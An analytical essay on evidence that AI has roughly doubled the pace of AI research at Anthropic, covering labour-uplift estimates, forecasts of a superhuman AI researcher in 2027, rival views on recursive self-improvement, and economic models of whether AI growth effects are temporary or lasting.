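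If the labour uplift instead stopped at four, the speed-up would be a single boost that fades. Half of the increase in software's growth rate would be gone after about five months with r at 1, or almost eleven months with r at 2. The researchers would still be working four times as fast as without AI, but on harder problems.

Better AI can supply the growing uplift. This feedback from software to research input can lead to an explosion when r is above 1, but sustaining a faster pace requires less feedback. If a 1 percent improvement in software leads, through better AI researchers, to a further improvement of x percent, the feedback multiplies software's long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − x), as long as computing power and staff keep growing. Doubling software's growth rate for good takes an x of 0.5. Doubling the rate of overall progress takes an x of 0.6 to 0.67, because software has to improve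 2.5 to 3 times as fast. These values are all below 1, so the faster pace could last even without an explosion.

### What staff report and what their code suggests

The most direct way to measure labour uplift is to ask the people who use the tools. In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A company survey in March had found a median uplift of 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how the survey question was worded and how long people spent answering it.

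Such answers may well be wrong. In METR's randomized experiment in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. These figures probably understate the speedup, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

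METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. But nobody has a much better method for studying the inside of a lab, and METR (2026) itself uses surveys as a cheap but flawed complement to other evidence.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Kwa supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the labour uplift is then the square root of eight, or 2.83.

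This result barely depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. For values of σ from 0.5 to 2, the labour uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91. If the two kinds of work are complements, researchers shift time away from coding, so an eightfold increase in code implies a very large gain in output per hour of coding. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour explains the same increase.

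The value of the code makes more of a difference. If AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI code also takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough estimate from METR's early experiment, the uplift is around 2. Researchers may also be writing things they hardly need, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. But if AI makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone and notes that others at METR disagree.

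One reader of Kwa's analysis objected that people can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, even the increase in useful code overstates how much AI speeds up research.

| Evidence | Period | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey | March 2026 | 4 |
| Kwa's estimate from code output | April to June 2026 | about 2.5 |
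| Anthropic staff polls | October 2026 | 12 |
| Cotra's estimate of what the pace requires | November 2026 | about 10 |

Cotra considers the agreement between the last two rows surprisingly good support, but the polls are too informal to be strong evidence. Applying Cotra's steps in reverse to Kwa's 2.5 gives software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is at the bottom of the range that METR would find unsurprising. The better models that arrived between the spring and October may explain part of the difference. The rest would have to come from AI's help with work other than coding, or from causes other than AI.

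Whether the pace can last depends more on how fast the uplift is growing than on its size. Growth may also be easier to measure, because if staff always exaggerate by the same factor, their answers still give the right growth rate. Their answers rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, equivalent to a 6.6-fold increase a year, although the two polls asked different questions. Code output was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. By Kwa's square-root rule, this is equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase in uplift a year, with most of the gain in the first of the two quarters.

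Growth at the rate in the staff polls would keep software improving twice as fast if r is about 1. Growth at the rate in the code figures would require an r of about 1.6. Both values are within the defensible range for AI software, so the doubled pace could either last or fade.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, reacted most strongly to METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. METR's two guesses imply a similar figure, since 80 percent of a doubling on a log scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The update also estimates that reality is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

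Few people had expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

All the authors of the update now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

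| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

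The first four methods continue a recent trend without explaining why it should continue. If the present speed-up began to fade, forecasts for 2027 would be somewhat too optimistic, but most would not be far wrong, because the period is so short. In the earlier example of a capability index whose growth rises from 15 to 29 points a year, a fading boost takes only three to four months longer than a lasting one to add the first 29 points.

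The date of February 2027 deserves less confidence. It comes from the few simulated histories in which progress had already sped up as much as METR estimates, and those tend to have the most extreme assumptions. The model gave the observed outcome less than a 4 percent chance, so it may be wrong, and selecting its fastest runs would not correct it. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for the reason their model had failed but could not reach a strong conclusion.

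### Davidson's three links

Tom Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but treats what happens afterwards as a separate question. Davidson divides the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion into three links and asks what METR's study shows about each.

The first link is that more capable models do more research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to. Quality-adjusted research labour seems to have grown very quickly while models gained only about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Davidson would have expected such an increase to take far more progress.

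More research labour could add little to total research effort if researchers have to wait for computing power. Davidson changes his view on this only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view, that additional labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But a shortage of chips could still limit progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. The doubling also doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, since some algorithms help only at larger scales.

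The last link is from research effort to better models. Davidson now thinks this link is a bit stronger, because some recent progress seems to have come from discoveries being easier to make than expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise this estimate more. If progress really is faster, at least one link must be stronger than people thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up. That exception is serious because an Anthropic researcher named hiring as the main cause.

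Davidson concludes that an explosion is now more likely but that "it could still go either way". This fits the evidence better than a confident forecast in either direction, because all of the observed speed-up happened while Anthropic was adding chips and people, and much of the uncertainty about r concerns what happens when it cannot add more.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam expects very rapid progress but no runaway. He is a technology forecaster and science fiction writer known for early, accurate predictions about cheap solar power. He argues mainly that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

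Naam granted that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and helps to improve itself. But he argued that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks, so a spectacular rise in a test score brings a much smaller gain in useful research. Keeping up the pace also takes exponentially more resources because new ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data, and read figures from OpenAI as further evidence that the loop in which AI improves AI is weak.

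Cotra's calculation also implies that labs need ever better AI just to maintain a given pace. Cotra and Naam disagree about how much improvements in AI add to research. By Naam's figure, the loop must become five to ten times stronger to reach a strength x of 1, so x is now 0.1 to 0.2. Under the formula 1/(1 − x), a loop of that strength raises the long-run growth rate of software by only 11 to 25 percent. If Naam is right, most of the doubling at Anthropic will fade or has some other cause.

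Naam wrote in September, before METR's study, that nothing was accelerating, and that claim now looks wrong. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to argue and raises the estimated slope from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its old value.

The argument about the strength of the loop holds up better, because research can speed up without the faster pace being able to sustain itself. Still, a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 is hard to reconcile with AI causing 80 percent of a doubling in research speed, unless the strong effect is temporary. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and calls for better data.

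### Narayanan's case that delegation is not acceleration

Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research and development AI does at each of several levels of automation. In September 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded that people were reading far too much into it. He argued that handing a task to AI does not automate it, that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that even an automated process may not speed up progress, let alone make it explosive.

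Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams whose code is now nearly all written by AI ship software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects the same in AI research as the share of tasks delegated to AI approaches 100 percent.

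A further reason is what Narayanan calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may converge on similar ideas. Labs may also end up aiming for productivity rather than progress, because productivity is easy to see at once and progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

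Narayanan also expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. On Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation was still at zero. Narayanan argues that if AI did learn to improve itself without people, the remaining obstacles to superintelligence would lie outside the lab.

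METR partly answered this by measuring how quickly the models improved as well as how much work the staff delegated. The models improved faster, but the improvement was in benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, which are the tasks Narayanan expects AI to take over. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws the opposite forecast from the same chart. Extending its trends, he finds that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the last tasks will be automated as steadily as the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

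Kwa's analysis helps quantify the human bottleneck. If each unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Assuming that researchers spend their time sensibly, Kwa infers that σ is probably at least 0.5. Even then, people can limit progress severely. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, free and unlimited code would raise the labour uplift to at most four if σ is 0.5, or about ten if σ is 0.7.

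An uplift of ten that has to keep growing therefore cannot come from coding alone, unless σ is close to or above 1. AI would also have to get better at choosing experiments and interpreting results. In April, Anthropic wrote that its acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". If that is still true, Narayanan's prediction of a speed-up without a runaway describes the next stage well. If AI is now acquiring judgment too, as the early signs METR heard about may indicate, the precedent from software engineering is much less relevant.

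Labs could also choose to keep people as a bottleneck. Narayanan thinks they should, because human involvement keeps people in control, and welcomes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. A lab that kept people in charge of important decisions for this reason would limit its own labour uplift.

### What Anthropic's threshold measures

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises it, for the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

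According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the doubling threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

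The policy's threshold is stricter than METR's comparison because its baseline is the fastest sustained rate. METR notes that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would inflate a ratio based on that period.

Neither condition specifies how long the faster pace must last. A single boost that doubled the pace of progress could meet the threshold immediately, even if half the increase disappeared within five months. A pace that rose by 10 percent every year would take more than seven years to meet it.

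## What do forecasts for the whole economy assume?

AI can raise output outside the labs in two ways. Firms can use it to produce today's goods and services more cheaply, and researchers in other fields can use it to find new ideas. Most published forecasts are mainly about cheaper production. Some leave out research, and others include an equation for it but give it little influence before 2030. In forecasts of explosive growth, production and research speed each other up.

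How long the gains in a forecast can last depends partly on what kind of invention it assumes AI to be. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had it, so its lasting effect was on the level of productivity. Inventions that lead to many others, like the dynamo, or that help scientists make discoveries, like the microscope, affect growth for longer. Baily and colleagues consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

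The forecasts differ widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, according to a summary of a February talk by Nicholas Bloom at Princeton (2026). The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1 percent over a decade.

### The formula behind the cautious forecasts

Acemoglu published that forecast in 2024. In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got an answer ten times as high. The formula gives the change in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined:

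productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of value added

The calculation applies a theorem by Charles Hulten (1978). If a task accounts for 1 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.1 percent more productive. The calculation includes labour's share because AI saves only labour costs. The inputs in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers try their own values.

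| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | about 10 |

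Aghion and Bunel use a higher value for every input. None is more than three times as high, but the differences multiply. Even so, they estimate that AI adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

Both results are level effects, because costs stop falling once firms have adopted AI for these tasks. The MIT Stone Center warns that the annual figures do not apply beyond the chosen period. Growth would stay faster only if at least one of the four inputs kept rising, but none can exceed 100 percent.

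The formula takes the stock of ideas as given, so it counts a laboratory's lower costs but leaves out the additional discoveries the laboratory makes with the money it saves. Suppose AI halved the cost of all research. Research makes up about 3.5 percent of American GDP, so the formula would show a gain of less than 2 percent. But if laboratories kept their budgets unchanged and did twice as much research, the level of technology would eventually be 26 percent higher, assuming returns to research, r, of one third. Much of that gain would take decades to arrive, so the omission matters less for a ten-year forecast than for a longer one.

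### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a similar formula for production and adds an equation for ideas. In its model, AI affects only cognitive work, which employs about 62 percent of American workers. The model stops in 2030, mainly because it does not include advanced robots.

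The three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it saves. They all begin in mid-2026, when AI does an estimated 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | – | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those done with AI | – | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
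| Share of all tasks done with AI | – | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Cost saving on each | – | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP growth, percent a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Growth of the stock of ideas, percent a year | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 2.02 |

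Korinek and colleagues describe these as scenarios rather than predictions and give them no probabilities. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use. The typical respondent's answers lead to roughly the substantial scenario.

GDP rises by much more than TFP because automation moves work from people to capital, and firms can add capital much faster than the country can add workers. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent, and almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

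### How much of the 15 percent comes from research?

The model uses the idea production function and sets 1 − φ to 2.86 and the crowding exponent, λ, to 1. The value of 2.86 comes from Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, converted to the model's units. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI raises research input and GDP by the same percentage.

At the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario, GDP and research input are both 32 percent above the path without AI. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent above that path, so it does not yet slow research much more than it would without AI, and new ideas arrive about 30 percent faster. Averaged over the previous twelve months, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent instead of 1.67 percent.

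AI adds 13.4 percentage points to GDP growth in that year. The faster growth of ideas accounts for at most 0.35 of those points, or less than 3 percent of the total. About 6 points come directly from cheaper tasks, and the remaining 7 or so come from additional capital, after subtracting the output lost to unemployment. If research input stayed 32 percent higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent higher, but that would take decades.

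The split understates the role of research because the model includes AI research in the assumed cost savings, not in the equation for ideas. Korinek and colleagues note that those savings in effect include the gains from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion to the working paper, says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. Faster AI research could therefore account for most of the 15 percent, even though the model attributes it to production.

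The contribution from other research is small because of the rule assumed for its budget. If AI multiplied research input by ten instead of 1.32, the growth of ideas would initially rise to almost 17 percent a year under the same equation. Korinek and colleagues make the weak-link argument that physical tasks hold research back, which would make a tenfold increase hard to achieve across all fields. But research involves more cognitive work than the average industry, so AI could well raise research input by more than it raises GDP.

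Korinek and colleagues say their model probably gives a lower bound on how much AI could speed up technological progress. At least two of the economists who reviewed the model also thought it might underestimate this effect. In the model, new ideas never help AI take over more tasks, which rules out the feedback that causes explosive growth in other models.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

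In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, but say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

They advise people to estimate the level of GDP first, by asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Doubling GDP in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, GDP would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. A slow start raises the rate needed later. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling GDP by year 15 would take 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

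This shows how large a claim double-digit growth is, but not whether the claim is wrong. People have never seen a country become ten times as rich in 15 years, so their intuitions about that may be no better than their intuitions about growth rates.

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Even a textbook model with no research in it can produce one in the short term if machines replace workers quickly enough. They argue that double-digit growth in practice would need all of the following:

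- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- Technology grows explosively because AI automates research and development.

A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because the conditions are not independent. AI that could automate research would also make it easier to automate everything else. If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

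The economy may be able to grow at double-digit rates for a short period without explosive growth in technology. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent while ideas outside AI arrive only slightly faster than they do now. Sustaining such growth for decades would be much harder without faster research, because AI would eventually run out of tasks to take over.

Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which the parties agreed in August, the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. (A November article, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup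 Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), gives some different names and a larger stake for Moll, at the same odds.)

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side needs a 20 percent chance of winning to break even. Two people who put the chance at 25 percent and 15 percent could therefore take opposite sides, although both think such growth is unlikely. The bet's threshold for fast growth is also higher than the essay's, so Moll would still win the bet after several years of 12 percent growth, even though such growth would contradict the essay.

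### Forecasters who expect automated research to matter more

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they doubt that it will cause an explosion in GDP.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that AI could make economic growth explosive. With a given stock of ideas, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output. If some of those workers do research, everyone can use their discoveries, so output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Growth could then become explosive if a richer economy built more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that they do not decisively rule out explosive growth.

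Moll and Imas reply that AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy. Estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find also give reason for caution. If r is 0.32, as estimated for the US economy, full automation of research would make growth explosive in the Cobb-Douglas case only if machines also did more than 68 percent of ordinary production. Capital's share of income, a rough measure of how much machines do, is now about 40 percent in the US and reaches 55 percent in the extreme Anthropic scenario. Explosive growth in technology therefore depends on fast automation across the whole economy, which is the first condition on Moll and Imas's list.

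This threshold is calculated as if all research were a single field. It is lower in Davidson and colleagues' model, where progress in software speeds up research in other fields. The doubled pace of AI research at Anthropic makes their argument more relevant, but it does not show how strongly software affects research in medicine, energy or materials.

*GATE* includes both production and research. It combines models of how computing power improves AI, automation across the economy, and semi-endogenous growth. Using the model's default settings, Epoch AI found that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year required AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of those tasks.

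AI also does 30 percent of tasks in the extreme Anthropic scenario, where growth is 15 percent. So the two models give fairly similar growth rates for a similar amount of automation, although they treat research differently. The larger disagreement is about how soon AI will do that much of the economy's work and whether automation will then continue.

Better models may not resolve this disagreement. Coey doubts that Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model will persuade AI optimists, because its building blocks are at least ten years old and are not specific to AI. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups disagree because they held different beliefs before they considered AI.

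### What US productivity data show so far

AI's effect on American productivity appears small so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think this is probably due to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the second half of the year.

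Erik Brynjolfsson, director of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, is more optimistic. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent. Brynjolfsson sees this as the start of a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI begins to pay off. He cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

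Bloom and colleagues asked 6,000 executives about AI through surveys that central banks already ran. According to the summary from Princeton, about 70 percent of their firms use AI, but it has had little effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expect it to double productivity growth over the next three years.

Even if AI is going to transform the economy, today's data would hardly show it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of those. With the cost savings they assume at the start, the formula gives a total productivity gain of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024. The three scenarios barely diverge before 2028, so the small effect in the Federal Reserve paper is consistent with all of them. By the same formula, AI can explain only a small part of the additional 1.3 percentage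 points of productivity growth that Brynjolfsson found in a single year.

Official statistics also measure AI's contribution badly. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it includes enormous spending on data centres. It can also understate the wider benefits, partly because companies often record the cost of training models as a current expense instead of an investment.

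That investment is better evidence of what companies expect than of what AI has achieved. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025, and from forecasts that this would roughly double in 2026. They calculate that investment on this scale is consistent with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Even if the companies are right, the boom could raise the level of technology once without permanently raising its growth rate.

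### Why these forecasts say little about steady-state growth

The forecasts cover between four and fifteen years, which is too short to distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. Half of the additional growth from a single boost to research could remain after ten years or more. Automation also brings fast growth while it spreads, whether or not that growth can last.

Growth rates in 2030 range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent across the Anthropic scenarios, but the steady-state growth rates are identical because no scenario changes the exponents in the equation for ideas or the growth of the labour force. If AI stopped taking over tasks and stopped getting cheaper, growth would eventually return to the path without AI.

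Even that path is not a steady state that could last forever. The model keeps ideas growing at 1.67 percent a year by letting the share of GDP spent on research rise by 2.8 percent a year, while the labour force grows by 0.33 percent. Because a richer economy also spends more on research, the drag falls from 2.86 to 1.86, and the growth of ideas is

(0.33 + 2.8) / 1.86 = 1.68 percent a year

which matches the assumed rate apart from rounding. The research share cannot keep rising forever. When it stops, the growth of ideas falls towards 0.33/1.86, or less than 0.2 percent a year, in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues have no need to deal with this in a forecast that ends in 2030.

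The model's production formula also limits how much AI can raise TFP. If AI did all cognitive work for free, physical work would limit the economy, and measured TFP would be about 2.6 times as high as without AI. At the extreme scenario's 2030 pace, the remaining gain would take about 13 years. After that, growth could stay high only if machines also took over physical work or if research sped up much more than the model allows.

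Moll and Imas's baseline is just as compatible with a level effect. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is 35 percent larger after 15 years. To double in size instead, it would need a level effect of about 49 percent, spread over those 15 years. Its growth would average 4.7 percent a year but could return to 2 percent in year 16. Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

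The bet would not settle the question either. A single year of 15 percent growth could come from a one-time rush to adopt AI. Even without such a year by 2033, AI might have permanently raised growth from 2 to 4 percent.

Even an enormous improvement in one technology can leave the economy's growth rate about the same. Conversable Economist (2026) recounts Jones's point that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2 percent. Growth might have been lower without computers, so they may have raised it while a slowdown elsewhere hid the effect.

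## How should a forecaster decide which effect applies?

Suppose a forecaster learns that AI has made research twice as fast and wants to know how much better technology will be in 5, 30 or 100 years. They need to find out, in this order:

1. what exactly AI has doubled
2. whether the factor keeps growing
3. whether better technology supplies more research input
4. how quickly research gets harder in that field
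5. how long the forecast is compared with the transition

The order matters because a mistake about what doubled carries through every later step.

The example uses the same economy as before, with λn at 4 percent and φ at −2.1, so technology used to grow by 1.29 percent a year. The 4 percent comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which rounds down Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015.

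### What did AI multiply?

"Twice as fast" can describe a task, a researcher's whole job, the total output of research, or progress itself, and the same AI tools speed up each by a different amount. The table starts from the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. The first three figures come from Kwa (2026), and the last also uses Redwood Research's assumption that software accounts for two thirds of AI progress and training compute for the rest.

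| What grew | Factor | Assumption behind the step |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 | – |
| A researcher's output | 2.8 | Coding used to take half of the researcher's time |
| Research output | 1.8 | Labour has a weight of 0.55, computing power 0.45 |
| AI progress | 1.5 | Training compute grows as before |

In the worked example, doubling total research output eventually puts technology 25 percent above its old path. If AI only doubles each researcher's output, the gain is 13 percent, using the same weight of 0.55 on labour. If it only doubles coding speed, the gain is 6 percent. The 0.55 is a guess about AI labs, and the weight could be very different for a chemistry laboratory.

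Even the effect on a single job depends on which tasks people time. METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends half the day on documents and half on code, and whose coding becomes twice as fast. The tasks the engineer did before AI now take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 33 percent. The tasks the engineer does now would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 50 percent. The true gain in value lies between the two if the engineer divides the day sensibly. When coding becomes five times as fast in a similar example, the range widens to between 67 and 200 percent, because people take on work that was not worth doing before.

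The best evidence is therefore a measure of what a whole research group produces. Timing individual tasks is a poor substitute, and it is getting harder. METR found its time records unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once. If only task speeds or staff surveys are available, the forecaster should convert them into research output using a range of weights on labour. Redwood Research considers weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so a fourfold labour uplift could mean 1.5 to 2.6 times as much research output.

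### Does the factor keep growing?

The rest of the example assumes that AI did double research output. Technology will keep growing twice as fast, at 2.58 percent a year, only if AI keeps raising research productivity by another 4 percent a year after the initial doubling; otherwise the faster growth fades.

Forecasters often leave out a middle case, in which AI keeps improving for, say, 20 years and then stops. Growth would stay at 2.58 percent for those 20 years and then gradually fall, and technology would end up 62 percent above its old path.

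To find out which case applies, a forecaster needs to measure the same factor repeatedly, using the same question or the same tasks each time. A steep trend in test scores is not enough, since it could come from a single boost. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the recent pace of AI progress, describes a hypothetical case in which the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every 3.5 months for two years, then goes back to doubling every 7 months. AI would stay two years ahead of the old trend, handling tasks about ten times as long, but it would advance no faster than before.

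If nobody has measured the factor more than once, the safest assumption is that tools already in use give a single boost. The forecaster can still give some probability to continued growth, but should be able to say what will keep improving and for how long.

### Does better technology supply more research input?

In most fields, such as corn breeding, the product being improved does not carry out the research. AI software is the main exception, and chips are a partial one because they run the AI researchers.

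Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a number borrowed from the study of epidemics:

reproduction number = share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity / rate at which research gets harder

An improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the reproduction number is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1. This number equals returns to research, r, if research input rises in proportion to improvements in software and none of the gain is lost. But part of the gain can be lost, for instance when staff cannot review all the experiments that AI proposes. If r is 1.5 and only 60 percent of the gain remains, the reproduction number is 0.9.

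In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds up research without changing the reproduction number. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence for or against a self-sustaining loop. The length of each cycle also limits the speed. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 44 percent a year, however much research the lab does.

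Labs also learn from each other. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work and gain 0.3 more from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because the total is 1.1. An estimate for one company can therefore miss feedback across the industry.

To get direct evidence, a forecaster would measure how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that produces the next generation. Without that evidence, the forecaster can look at how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this measure because people can already observe it.

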